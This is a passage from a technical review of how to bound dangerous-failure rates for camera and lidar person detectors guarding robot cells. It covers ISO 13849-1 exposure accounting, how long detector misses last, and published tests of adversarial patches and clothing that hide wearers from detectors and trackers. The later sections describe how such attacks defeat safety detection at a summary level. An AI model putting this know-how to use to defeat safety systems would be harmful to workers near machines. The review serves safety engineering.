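N is the number of checks per hour, P(F) is the probability of a prediction failure, and P(D | F) is the probability that a prediction failure leads to contact. With one check every 4 ms, N is 900,000.

Thumm and colleagues estimated P(F) by running the system on Human3.6M, a public dataset of recorded human movements, where they found 436 prediction failures. They estimated P(D | F) by replaying the failures in simulation, placing the person at random positions and angles around the robot and starting at a random moment in a recorded pick-and-place movement. The robot touched the person four times in 2.65 × 10¹¹ placements (about 600 million for each prediction failure).

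Four contacts in that many placements are a share of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, but four is too small a number to give a reliable share. Thumm and colleagues used the Clopper-Pearson method, which gives an upper limit for a probability from the number of events and trials. To be 99.999% confident of the final figure, they needed about 99.9995% confidence in each of the two probabilities. At that level, the upper limit for P(D | F) is about 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹, more than five times the observed share. With their value of 1.3% for P(F), the result is

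900,000 × 0.013 × 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

This matches the published bound and is just below the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶. Using the observed share of contacts instead of its upper limit would give about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. If contacts stayed as rare, simulating more placements would bring the bound closer to that figure and need only computing time.

Thumm and colleagues compared their method with three others on the same test data. The first assumes, as ISO 13855 does, that a person can move at up to 2.0 m/s in any direction. The second makes all the spheres large enough to hold for a whole prediction at once. The third calculates their size from a normal distribution instead of measured errors.

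| Method | Median volume kept free | Contacts | Bound on PFH_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of 2.0 m/s in any direction | 0.686 m³ | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Spheres that hold for a whole prediction | 0.413 m³ | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Spheres sized separately for each joint and time | 0.090 m³ | 4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Spheres sized from a normal distribution | 0.011 m³ | 24,722 | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

The main method keeps 7.6 times less space free than the ISO 13855 assumption, so the robot can work closer to the person, but its PFH bound is about six times higher and almost reaches the PL d limit. Spheres based on a normal distribution were supposed to miss one joint position in 10,000 but missed 68 in 10,000, and their PFH bound was about 17,000 times that of the main method. An engineer who put a normal distribution into IEC's formula without measuring the errors could make the same mistake.

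### Allowing for overlapping test data

Each prediction uses the last 50 body positions. Successive predictions share 49 of these, so if one fails, the next is likely to fail too. Counting them as independent tests would make the estimate of P(F) look more certain than it is.

Thumm and colleagues therefore calculated the *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that a set of correlated ones is worth:

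L = 1 + 2 × (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)

effective sample size = number of predictions ÷ (2 × L)

ρ₁ is the correlation between failures in neighbouring predictions, ρ₂ the correlation between failures two predictions apart, and so on. The dataset has 50 frames a second and the predictor uses 25, so each recording appears twice, once for each set of alternate frames. Dividing by 2 removes this duplication.

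Suppose the correlation between neighbouring predictions is 0.9 and falls by 10% with each further step. The correlations then add up to 9, so L is 19, and 10,000 predictions give only as much information as 263 independent ones. If 1% of the predictions fail, the estimated failure rate is 1% either way, but its upper limit at 95% confidence is about 2.7% for 263 independent predictions, compared with 1.2% for 10,000.

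The hourly formula doesn't require the checks to be independent. The average number of failed checks per hour is the number of checks per hour multiplied by the average probability of failure, even if the failures come in long runs. One contact is likely to last for several checks, so counting each check separately can only overestimate the number of accidents. The binomial formula for a missed approach does require independence, but Thumm and colleagues don't need that formula because they never assume that a later frame will correct an earlier failure.

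### What the bound doesn't cover

Thumm and colleagues limit their claim to their test distribution, in which a person is always within 10 m of the robot and in its path for 2.3 minutes an hour. If contacts increase in proportion to the time in the robot's path, the bound passes 10⁻⁶ at about 2.4 minutes, only seven seconds more. Thumm and colleagues also removed movements faster than 2.0 m/s from the test data to match the ISO 13855 assumption, but a person who suddenly pulls a hand back can exceed that speed.

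All 436 failures come from one test subject, and the recordings that set the size of the spheres come from another. The 265 billion placements show precisely how often these failures would lead to contact, but they add no new human movements. Failures with another person might bring the robot much closer. The 99.999% confidence doesn't account for this possibility, so it applies to the simulation more than to the robot's behaviour around people in general.

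The system also assumes that exactly one person is present the whole time. Thumm and colleagues leave the case of people entering and leaving the workspace to future work, but people do enter and leave the example cell. In their trials with a real robot arm, the robot always stopped before the person could reach it. The median computing time was 66 ms per prediction, while a new camera image arrives every 40 ms, and they also leave timing guarantees to future work.

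They call the bound "necessary but not sufficient" for PL d. ISO 13849-1 also sets requirements for the control system's structure, its self-checks, protection against a common cause disabling several parts, and measures against software faults. Their system has a single channel with no backup hardware, so it can't on its own reach Category 3, which requires the system to keep working after any single fault.

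### Is exposure counted twice?

The 2.3 minutes raise a problem that also affects the example cell. ISO 13849-1 sets the required performance level (PL) with a risk graph, a decision tree based on how severe the injury could be, how often or how long people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. Changing exposure from "seldom" to "frequent" raises the required level by one step. For a severe injury that people can hardly avoid, the required level is PL d with seldom exposure and PL e with frequent exposure.

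The achieved level normally does not depend on exposure. Ding and colleagues calculate it only from properties of the control system, as does ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a technical report with more exact formulas. But a detector's PFH falls when fewer people approach, so low exposure could give a quiet site both a lower required level and a better achieved level.

The main argument against crediting exposure in the achieved figure is that the PFH limits already depend on it. At the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour, a machine that runs 2,000 hours a year would have a 0.002 probability of a dangerous failure each year. According to Goldman and Tsotsos, the highest tolerable risk of death for workers in large British industrial plants is 0.001 a year. If every dangerous failure killed the same worker, PL d would allow twice that risk. The limit makes sense only because some failures happen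 when nobody is close, and others leave the person time to get away.

Exposure also changes after installation. A new shelf beside the robot could double the number of people walking past without anyone recalculating the PFH. If a person were always in the robot's path, the bound of Thumm and colleagues would be 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ × 60 ÷ 2.3, or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is PL a instead of PL d.

The argument for including exposure is that a probability per approach can't be converted into failures per hour without the number of approaches per hour. The sensor specification also divides by a demand rate. Fewer accidents happen when fewer people approach the robot, and a figure that ignored this would be wrong.

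Both arguments are sound, and they are compatible as long as exposure lowers the result only once. Pai's aircraft calculation uses the number of signs per flight only once, to convert a limit per flight into a limit per taxi operation. For a machine, an engineer can calculate the achieved figure with the real approach rate and answer "frequent" in the risk graph. Alternatively, the engineer can keep the graph's answer and calculate the achieved figure with a fixed demand rate, which must be no lower than the real one.

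Four demands an hour, the rate implied for the stricter sensor classes, would be a natural choice. It is also the threshold in the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1, which recommends rating exposure as "frequent" if people are exposed more than once in 15 minutes.

Suppose a detector misses one approach in four million (2.5 × 10⁻⁷), and one person a day approaches a machine that could cause a severe, hard-to-avoid injury.

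| Use of exposure | Achieved, per hour | Limit, per hour | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both figures | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ (PL d) | 100 times |
| Only in the achieved figure | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ (PL e) | 10 times |
| Only in the risk graph | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ (PL d) | none |

Counting exposure twice gives the detector a margin ten times larger than either of the other calculations supports. Counting exposure only in the risk graph gives the strictest result, because the graph has only two options for exposure and can't fully reflect how rarely people approach.

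The effect on the robot of Thumm and colleagues depends on how an assessor arrives at PL d. They adopt it as the usual target for collaborative robots instead of working through a risk graph for their test scenario. The 2015 edition allows the answer "seldom" if exposure takes up no more than a twentieth of the operating time, or 3 minutes an hour, and occurs no more than once in 15 minutes. A person in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes an hour, in four visits or fewer, would qualify. If the assessor reaches PL d this way, the 2.3 minutes count twice. With the answer "frequent", a severe injury that is hard to avoid requires PL e, and the bound is 9.5 times too high for that level. If the person could realistically avoid the injury, PL d is correct even with frequent exposure, and the bound meets it.

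Engineers could make the same mistake with avoidance. The risk graph already lowers the required level when people can get out of the way, so an engineer who leaves out the eight people in ten who would have stopped by themselves counts their caution twice. IEC's report on the reasoning behind required levels, *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2024), treats exposure, avoidance and demand rate as separate parameters and has a section on their logical independence. They stay independent only if the engineer counts all ten approaches or assumes in the risk graph that nobody can get away.

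## Do natural misses persist from one frame to the next?

The binomial formula is valid only if misses in successive frames are independent. That is doubtful for natural misses, the ones nobody causes on purpose, because successive frames are so similar. In the 40 ms between frames, a person walking at 1.6 m/s moves 6.4 cm, and their clothes, their posture, the light and any pallet in front of their legs hardly change.

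Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, argue that a self-driving car's detections of an object are highly correlated when they are close together in time, because the chance of finding the object depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. In their example, a lidar detector finds a distant car for some time, misses it in three successive scans, probably because black surfaces absorb laser light, and then finds it again. Before the gap, a tracker might put the probability that the car exists at 99.9%. If misses were independent and occurred in 5% of scans, three in a row would lower this to 11%, and the tracker would probably drop a car that is still on the road. If the tracker instead allows for spells in which a car is undetectable, with a half-life of one scan, the probability falls only to 87.5%.

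Motro and Ghosh built these spells into a tracker and tested it on 281 vehicles from KITTI. A score that combines misses, false alarms and confused identities rose only slightly, from 86.4 to 86.6 with a strong lidar detector and from 73.4 to 74.7 with a weaker detector. They suggest that few unexpected misses were left for the strong detector because their tracker already allowed for cars hidden behind other objects and used low-confidence detections. This is some evidence that misses in successive frames are only weakly dependent once hidden objects are set aside. But a rare long miss barely changes an average score, and the test covered vehicles, not people.

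### Misses tied to the image and misses tied to the scene

An *image-tied* miss depends on accidental details of one picture, such as sensor noise, blur, or how the person lines up with the detector's internal grid. A *scene-tied* miss depends on the person or the surroundings, such as crouching, dark clothes in a dark corner, or a shelf blocking the view. Salay and colleagues make the same contrast between errors caused by rain and errors caused by a reflective car body.

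Taking more frames helps with misses tied to the image, because the details change from one picture to the next, but not with misses tied to the scene, which last until the person or the scene changes. For example, a person who is half hidden for the whole detection window is half hidden in every frame.

The still-image results listed by Feifel and colleagues show that detectors miss largely hidden people far more often than visible ones, and this difference alone makes successive misses dependent. The example cell's miss rate of 10% comes from a mixture in which three images in ten show a largely hidden person, with a miss rate of 27%, and the rest have a miss rate of 3%. Suppose each person stays hidden or visible throughout the approach, and that misses are independent for any one person. After a single miss, there is a 79% chance that the person is hidden, so the chance of a miss in the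 next frame rises from 10% to 22%.

### Misses that last one frame

Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2019) studied single-frame misses in *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors*. They counted a frame as a momentary miss if the detector's confidence in an object was below 0.6 and at least 10% lower than in the frame before, while its confidence in the frames immediately before and after was at least 0.5. They ran three detectors on 73 videos of people, animals and vehicles, totaling 8,140 frames, and inspected every momentary miss for its cause.

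| Detector | Momentary misses | Visible cause, such as blur or occlusion | Anchor boundary | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD (VGG16 version) | 367 (4.5% of frames) | 262 | 73 | 32 |
| SSD (ResNet50 version) | 333 (4.1%) | 239 | 61 | 33 |
| M2Det | 264 (3.2%) | 160 | 75 | 29 |

Hosoya and colleagues propose that anchor boundaries cause the misses that have no visible reason. Detectors of this type score a fixed set of boxes, called *anchors*, in various positions and sizes. As an object moves or grows, the best-fitting anchor changes, and near that change, the anchor boundary, both the old and the new anchor can score badly. To test this, they enlarged, shrank and shifted the image of a momentary miss in small steps. In a typical case, the score was lowest near the object's original size and recovered when the object was made larger or smaller. They then changed the training so that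 a borderline anchor counted partly as a match instead of fully or not at all. Misses at anchor boundaries fell from 73 to 11, from 61 to 14 and from 75 to 19, while overall accuracy stayed about the same or improved.

A miss at an anchor boundary is image-tied, but it can still last for several frames. At 25 frames a second, a person 4 m from a camera and walking straight toward it at 1.6 m/s grows in the image by about 1.6% per frame, slightly less than the roughly 2% steps in the resizing test. If the dip in the score covered a 6% change in size, the person would cross it in 0.15 s, or about four frames. A camera at 50 frames a second would capture seven or eight frames in the same dip. A person who stopped at the wrong distance could stay in it, with only sensor noise to vary the result. A higher frame rate therefore helps against image-tied misses only if the extra frames differ enough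 from each other.

The study counts only isolated misses, leaving out any two in a row, so it can't show that most misses are short. Some of the frames it counts aren't misses at the common confidence threshold of 0.5, because a drop from 0.7 to 0.55 qualifies. Comparing isolated misses with all misses would be a simple test of independence. If misses were independent and the miss rate were 0.1, 81% of misses would have detections in both neighbouring frames. Hosoya and colleagues don't give the total number of misses, so their figures don't allow this comparison. They also don't state the frame rate.

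Engineers of video systems call brief losses of detection *flicker*, and some design their systems on the assumption that losses will be brief. *Albireo* (2026), a framework for running object detection on small devices, retains a confirmed object through at most two consecutive misses. If the detector ran 25 times a second, this rule would cover 80 ms. The limit is a cautious design choice, not a measurement of how long flicker lasts.

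An earlier test, *Large-Scale Object Detection of Images from Network Cameras* (2018), compared the detector YOLO with human counts on 180 images from three cameras, taken one second apart. During 12 seconds when exactly one person was at a roadside café, YOLO reported zero, one or two people at different moments. A missed person can evidently be found again within seconds. But a miss of 40 ms and a miss of 0.9 s would look the same in these data, and only the longer one would defeat the robot cell.

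### Misses that last a second or more

A *run of misses* is an unbroken series of frames in which the detector misses the same person, and the *persistence time* is the average duration of these runs in seconds. If misses are independent and the miss rate is 0.1, each run has a 90% chance of ending at the next frame, and the average run lasts 1.1 frames.

*ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (2020) reports baseline measurements from ten minutes of simulated driving with cameras running at 15 frames a second. The number of successive frames in which the detector YOLOv3 missed a pedestrian followed an exponential distribution. Independent misses would produce this distribution, but so would strongly dependent ones. The only requirement is that a run of misses has the same chance of ending at each new frame, whether that chance is 90% or 5%. At 5%, the average run would last 20 frames,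 or 0.8 s at 25 frames a second, which is twice the slower walker's window. The figures that matter are therefore the average run length and the lengths of any runs too long to fit the exponential distribution.

Mao, Yang and Dally (2019) found such exceptions in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*. They ran a detector called R-FCN on 120 video clips with 666 tracked objects, most often cars, and measured how many frames passed between each object's first appearance and its first detection. If the detector found every object with the same probability p in every frame, the average delay would be 1/p − 1 frames, and long delays would become exponentially rarer. The measured delays roughly followed this pattern, except that far more objects than expected had extremely long delays. Mao and colleagues attribute these to "hard instances", objects that the detector keeps missing. A mixture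 of image-tied and scene-tied misses would be expected to give this result, with image-tied misses producing the exponential part and scene-tied misses producing the excess.

Mao and colleagues cap every delay at 30 frames to keep the hard instances from dominating the average, reasoning that a later detection is too late to matter. For a safety function, the capped cases are the important ones. A miss that lasts for the whole detection window is a *persistent miss*. Raising the frame rate cannot bring the share of missed approaches below the share with a persistent miss.

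R-FCN's average delay, calculated over six false-alarm levels, was 9.0 frames. By the paper's formula, that corresponds to a detection probability of only 0.1 per frame. Yet the same detector had a mean average precision of 0.64, which it couldn't reach if it found objects in only a tenth of the frames. The two figures use different confidence thresholds, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is wide. Either the first frames are much harder than the average frame, perhaps because an object just entering the picture is only partly visible, or a minority of objects accounts for most of the delay. Both possibilities would be bad for a cell where the window opens when somebody steps into view.

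Standard accuracy scores barely change when a detector misses the first few frames of each object. When Mao and colleagues deleted the first five detections of every object from R-FCN's output, mean average precision fell only from 0.64 to 0.63, while the average delay rose from 9.0 to 13.8 frames. Five frames are half of the slower walker's window and more than the faster walker's entire window. Similarly, a detector that saved computing power by fully analysing only every tenth frame, and carrying its results over to the frames between, had a higher mean average precision than a half-trained detector that analysed every frame (0.613 against 0.567) but a slightly longer delay (11.6 frames against 11.2).

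For people, the most direct evidence comes from a robot driving around a university campus. Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Scores*, ran a lidar person detector on 27 recordings and measured the gaps in which it reported nobody within 0.30 m of a person's true position. They counted a gap only if the detector had found the person continuously for the half second before it and found them again afterwards. Even so, enough gaps lasted a second or more to compare trackers on them. Such gaps would be very rare if misses were independent. At ten scans a second, a common rate for this kind of lidar, and a miss rate as high as 0.5, only one run of misses in 512 would last ten scans or more.

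Some gaps aren't detector mistakes. People in crowds hide each other, and a box 0.35 m off counts as a miss, although it would probably still stop a robot. But the counting rule leaves out people whom the detector never found, or lost and never found again.

Few trackers could bridge gaps in detection. After 1.0 s without a detection, the best of seven trackers reported the right person in roughly the right place in 45.4% of cases, the next best in 37.0%, and the other five in less than 1%. A version of the second-best tracker that was given the person's true identity and movement reached 86.8%, so most of the difficulty is in estimating where an unseen person has gone. Starting a track was also slow. Within 0.4 s of the first detection, the length of the slower walker's window, two of the trackers had established a stable track for about 47% of people. A track counted as stable only if it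 was correct for the whole following second, which is more than a robot needs in order to stop.

In video of crowds, misses of people who are hardly visible seem to last about as long. *GateTrace* (2026) examines why a tracking system fails to register people crossing a marked line. Its baseline system missed 65 or 66 crossings by people with low visibility. In 20 of them, no box within a second before or after the crossing could be matched to the person. Some of these may be two-second misses by the detector, but badly placed boxes or confusion between neighbours could also explain them. In another 23 cases, the system had boxes for the person but lost the crossing at a later step.

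In the PersonPath22 video dataset, 3.5% of the people are completely hidden for more than 10 s in total, according to *Large Scale Real-World Multi-Person Tracking* (2022). That total adds up separate periods, so it doesn't show how long any one of them lasted. No detector can find a fully hidden person from that camera position, however many frames it receives, but a second camera at a different angle could make the person visible.

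### Misses shortly before a collision

Long misses are dangerous only when somebody is close. Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2024), in *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection*, searched for such cases in Argoverse 1.1, a set of recordings from self-driving cars. They calculated the time to collision for each pedestrian the car could have reached, which gave 142 pedestrian tracks. They single out 17 encounters as including critical cases, in which a RetinaNet detector running on front-camera images missed the pedestrian or drew a box with an IoU below 0.5.

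In the one track that Lyssenko and colleagues plot in detail, the detector missed the pedestrian for a long time while they were far away, first found them 2.5 s before the calculated collision, and was missing them again, at closer range, at about 2.25 s. This pattern fits neither pure flicker nor a single lasting failure. Lyssenko and colleagues deliberately chose a detector of modest accuracy to collect a variety of failures, so the frequency of critical misses can't be applied to a better detector. They also don't report how long the misses lasted.

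Their results do suggest a cause. They measured optical flow, the apparent movement of pixels between two images, inside each pedestrian's box. The misses tended to coincide with sudden jumps in the flow, which may mean that something had just passed in front of the person. A score based on these jumps flagged all of the misses in the last second before a collision and 94% of those in the second before that, while also flagging up to 2% of correct detections. If the jumps do come from people disappearing behind objects, most critical misses in this dataset are scene-tied. On the road, the score couldn't warn of a pedestrian the detector has never found, because it needs at least two detections in the previous five images to estimate where the missing box should be.

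An earlier study, *Towards Safety-Aware Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Systems* (Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, 2022), found dangerous encounters in which the camera detections failed even after a tracker had processed them. It also found that two detectors with similar accuracy scores differed significantly in the number of critical encounters. Two detectors with the same miss rate could therefore have very different rates of dangerous failures per hour.

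The length of the gaps in detection can matter more than their number. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a self-driving car following another vehicle and varied the share of time the car detected that vehicle and the length of the gaps. More frequent detection made collisions rarer, but gap length had a much stronger effect. A car that seldom detected the vehicle ahead could still avoid hitting it as long as every gap was short.

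### Posture and camera angle

A miss that depends on posture or viewing angle lasts as long as the person stays within the range of angles that causes it:

duration of the miss = range of angles ÷ turning speed

If a detector missed people over a 30° range of body angles and someone turned through that range at 90° a second, the miss would last a third of a second, or about eight frames at 25 frames a second. An operator who stands side-on at a conveyor doesn't turn, so the miss could last for minutes. The comparison of detectors trained on CityPersons found higher miss rates for people seen from the side, but it isn't possible to work out from those rates the range of angles over which a detector misses a particular person.

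Cameras that look down on people are common in factories because they see over obstacles. *Robust Real-time Pedestrian Detection in Aerial Imagery on Jetson TX2* (2019) reports that YOLOv3, applied to aerial images, often detects a pedestrian in several frames and then misses the same person in the following ones. It gives no figures for how long these misses last. It proposes searching more closely around the places where the detector found people in the previous frame, and searching the whole image only every fifth frame, which is once a second at the intended five frames a second. Somebody who steps into view just after a full search could wait almost a second for the next one, whatever the detector's miss rate. In the example cell, this would exceed the slower walker's whole window of 0.40 s.

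None of these studies turned a person or a camera step by step through a range of angles, and none included people lying on the floor or crouching beside a machine. They do not establish the range of dangerous angles for a camera mounted above a robot.

### Run lengths in a robot cell

*Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) comes closer to the example cell. Its cameras watch the floor around a robot, divided into green, yellow and red zones, with red the most dangerous. On a 900-frame video of operators walking around, the system correctly placed people in the red zone 91.5% of the time, in the yellow zone 81.9% and in the green zone 57.4%. The 8.5% error in the red zone is close to the miss rate of 0.1 assumed for the example cell, although it also includes people the system found but put in the wrong zone.

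Like the per-image limit for airport signs, these percentages don't show how the errors were distributed over time. If an operator was in the red zone in 300 of the 900 frames, the 26 or so errors could have been scattered single frames, which a rule requiring one detection in ten frames would tolerate, or one unbroken run lasting about a second at 25 frames a second.

No study described here reports how many frames in a row a person is missed by a safety-grade detector, meaning one that its manufacturer designed and assessed for protecting people at machines. Thumm and colleagues give the most complete PFH calculation, for a robot cell, but they measured position errors for a person who was always in view, so their figures don't show how long a detector can miss someone. The campus recordings are the closest data, but they show people in a crowd, recorded by a lidar on a moving robot.

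The driving benchmark *nuScenes* (2019) includes two measures of how long misses last. Track initialization duration is the time from an object's appearance until its first detection, and longest gap duration is the longest time for which it goes undetected. If the system never tracks an object, both measures equal the object's entire time in view. *nuScenes* introduced them because many brief interruptions may be more acceptable than missing an object for several seconds. In a robot cell, the initialization duration could be compared directly with the detection window for someone walking in, and the longest gap with how long the tracker would keep a track of someone kneeling at the machine.

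## How long do deliberately caused misses last?

Some printed patterns make a detector miss the person wearing them, even though other people can see that person clearly. Researchers call the pattern an *adversarial patch* if it covers a small area, such as a sheet of cardboard, and an *adversarial garment* if it covers a shirt or a whole outfit. Many natural misses end when the person turns or steps out of a shadow, but a printed pattern moves with its wearer, so the miss could last for the whole approach.

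The number of dangerous failures per hour depends on whether a deliberately caused miss lasts from frame to frame. In a 2019 test, a printed T-shirt made a detector miss its wearer in 57% of video frames. In the example cell, the slower walker appears in ten frames, and a single detection stops the robot. If that walker wears the shirt and each frame is an independent trial, the detector misses all ten with a probability of 0.57¹⁰, or about 0.4%. If the shirt instead works throughout some approaches and not at all in others, the robot fails to stop in 57% of approaches, about 160 times as many.

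### Early tests at different distances and angles

Researchers at first doubted that printed patterns would work on anything that moves. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m, which corresponds to a few metres for a full-size sign. Depending on the type of pattern, 32% to 78% of the altered signs lost their effect on a YOLO detector at 0.5 m, and 82% to 93% did at 1.5 m. They concluded that a car would misread such a sign only from a small range of distances. They thought the problem might turn out to be a curiosity unless somebody found patterns that worked from most views.

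Their detector was weak, however. It found only 65% of the unaltered prints at 0.5 m and 28% at 1.5 m, so a pattern could cause few additional misses at the longer distance.

Also in 2017, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, made three-dimensional objects that image classifiers, which name the main object in a picture, misidentified from a wide range of viewpoints. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, one of these was a 3D-printed turtle that the classifier labeled a rifle from most angles. Changing the viewpoint therefore did not reliably protect classifiers, but the result did not show whether it would protect detectors, which have to find objects in a larger scene.

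Two years later, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) turned to person detection in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*. They used a patch printed on paper, which hid people from a YOLO detector, according to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023). Another survey, *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), describes this as the first physical attack on person detection.

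This kind of patch worked much less well on clothes. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, printed one on a T-shirt and filmed people walking in it. YOLOv2 missed the wearer in 18% of frames. With their own design, which allowed for the way cloth wrinkles, YOLOv2 missed the wearer in 57% of frames and Faster R-CNN, another detector in common use at the time, did so in 47%.

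That shirt worked well up to 4 m from the camera and up to 20° from straight ahead. It worked much less well beyond 7 m, and also at 30°, where part of the pattern was out of sight. YOLOv2 missed the wearer in 53% of frames when they crouched and in 32% when they sat. Xu and colleagues counted a detection only if its confidence was at least 0.7, so the shirt would probably cause fewer misses in a safety function with a lower threshold.

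A range of 4 m would matter little for a car, since most braking happens farther away. It would matter more in a robot cell whose camera sits beside the robot and faces the opening, because a person walks straight toward the camera over the last few metres, where the 2019 shirt worked best.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* that changes in viewing angle could cause "catastrophic drops" in the success of earlier printed patches. They covered whole T-shirts, skirts and dresses with a pattern and reported that detectors missed the wearers from different angles.

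### Clothing tests from 2025 and 2026

*Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (Zhou, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the most useful recent test for a safety calculation, because it gives results for whole video clips as well as for frames. A person wearing a printed shirt, trousers and hat started 3 m from the camera and walked in front of it. The camera was 2.5 to 3 m above the floor and looked down steeply, as many cameras above machines do. Each clip lasted about 3 s, or 180 frames, and the clips covered twelve directions, indoors and outdoors.

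YOLOv3 missed the person in 86.2% of frames on average, and in 19 of the 48 clips (39.6%) it missed the person in every frame. If misses were independent, the probability of missing the person in all 180 frames of a clip would be 0.862¹⁸⁰, or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹², so the misses were strongly dependent. Each clip lasts 3 s, which is more than seven times as long as the slower walker's detection window.

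Two weaker versions of the outfit show that the share of missed frames is a poor guide to how long misses last. When the person wore the outfit without the hat, the detector missed them in 61.7% of frames and throughout 12.5% of clips. With another version, it missed the person in more frames, 71.3%, but throughout only 4.2% of clips. Ranking the two versions by missed frames would therefore put them in the wrong order for the example cell's most lenient rule, under which a single detection stops the robot.

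Some of the 86.2% may be natural misses, because Zhou and colleagues' main comparison has no row for ordinary clothes to show how many people the detector misses anyway. In their simulations, even with the weakest of the patterns they compared, the detector missed the person in 7% of frames at a camera elevation of 40° and 53% at 70°. It may have trouble recognising people from above, whatever they wear.

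*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) compares adversarial clothes with ordinary ones, using thermal cameras and the YOLOv9 detector. Indoors, the detector missed 80% of images of people in adversarial clothes and 7% of images of people in ordinary clothes. Outdoors, it missed 77% and 8%. The effect fell quickly beyond 8 m.

| Test | Detector | Frames or images missed | Conditions |
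|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 2019 | YOLOv2 | 57% | Best within 4 m and 20° |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2025 | YOLOv3 | 86% | From 3 m, all directions, camera above |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2025 | YOLOv8 | 84% | Same clips |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2025 | Deformable DETR | 63% | Same clips |
| *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, 2026 | YOLOv9 | 80% indoors, 77% outdoors | Weaker beyond 8 m |

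Zhou and colleagues designed their outfit against YOLOv3 only, but it also worked on detectors built quite differently. The T-shirt that Xu and colleagues presented in 2019 hardly transferred between detectors. In their digital tests, a pattern made for one of their two detectors affected the other in at most 13% of frames.

Older patterns lose much of their effect on other detectors. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) placed a digital figure in patterned clothes on street backgrounds and tested ten detectors, including the recent YOLO26. The paper's own pattern succeeded in 86.2% of cases on average (coincidentally the same figure as in Zhou and colleagues' filmed test), while the 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues succeeded in 12.6%. Replacing a detector may therefore make an old pattern ineffective, but somebody can make a new one.

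Several other recent studies test a wide range of views. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) reports success against detectors that combine a visible-light and a thermal camera, from angles all around the person and distances of 2.5 to 20 m. It describes some earlier methods as effective only within 30° of straight ahead and between 3 and 6 m. The new method's advantage comes largely from simulating more views, and the results by distance and angle appear to be simulated too. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) filmed two actors turning in circles and reports that one shirt and pair of trousers worked against several detectors with added defences.

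Tests of deliberately caused misses rarely show how long a miss lasts. *VFACamou* (2026) filmed a person outdoors with continuously changing posture, viewpoint and distance, but reports only the share of frames with a miss, not the length of each run of missed frames. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) ran 20 separate trials at each combination of distance and angle. Even 20 successes in 20 trials would show only, with 95% confidence, that the patch's true success rate is above 86%.

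### What it takes to defeat a tracker

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) argued in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* that a pattern which only hides an object from the detector has little effect on a system with a tracker. At the settings they used, which earlier research recommends for a camera at 30 frames a second, the tracker starts a track after six consecutive detections and deletes it after 60 frames, or 2 s, without one. A pattern therefore has to work in 60 consecutive frames to delete the track. They translated this into a success rate of more than 98%, or 59 frames out of 60, which no pattern had reached.

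That translation treats a share of missed frames as if it were a run of consecutive misses. If frames were independent, a pattern that caused misses in 59 out of 60 frames on average would cause misses in all of any given 60 consecutive frames only 36% of the time. If misses come in runs, a much lower share is enough to produce a run that long. The outfit of Zhou and colleagues worked in 86% of frames, far below 98%, yet in about 40% of the clips the person went undetected for 3 s, long enough for a tracker with a 2 s memory to drop them.

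A tracker offers even less protection for somebody it has never seen. Suppose the example cell used the same rule of six consecutive detections to start a track. With 57% of frames missed, as for the 2019 T-shirt, and with independent misses, the probability of six detections in a row somewhere in the ten-frame window is

0.43⁶ × (1 + 4 × 0.57) ≈ 0.02

so the system would miss the person in 98% of approaches. Erasing an established track may require near-perfect success, but a mediocre pattern can stop a track from starting.

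Jia and colleagues also found that shifting the reported box defeats a tracker faster than removing the box does. The tracker follows the false movement and no longer connects the real object with its old track. In 20 recorded driving clips, this took two to three consecutive frames on average, and three frames worked almost every time. The real object was then missing until the tracker confirmed it again, which takes 0.2 s at the recommended settings, half of the slower walker's window. They altered the video digitally, so the result doesn't show that a printed pattern could do the same on a road.

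### Effects on a whole driving system

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether hiding objects from a detector changes what a car does. They filmed altered stop signs at distances from 45 m down to 4 m, measured how often each detector found them, and applied these rates to a simulated car with a tracker, a route planner and speed control. At 25 to 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), none of the five combinations of published attack pattern and detector made the car run a stop sign, although one detector missed the sign in up to 71% of frames.

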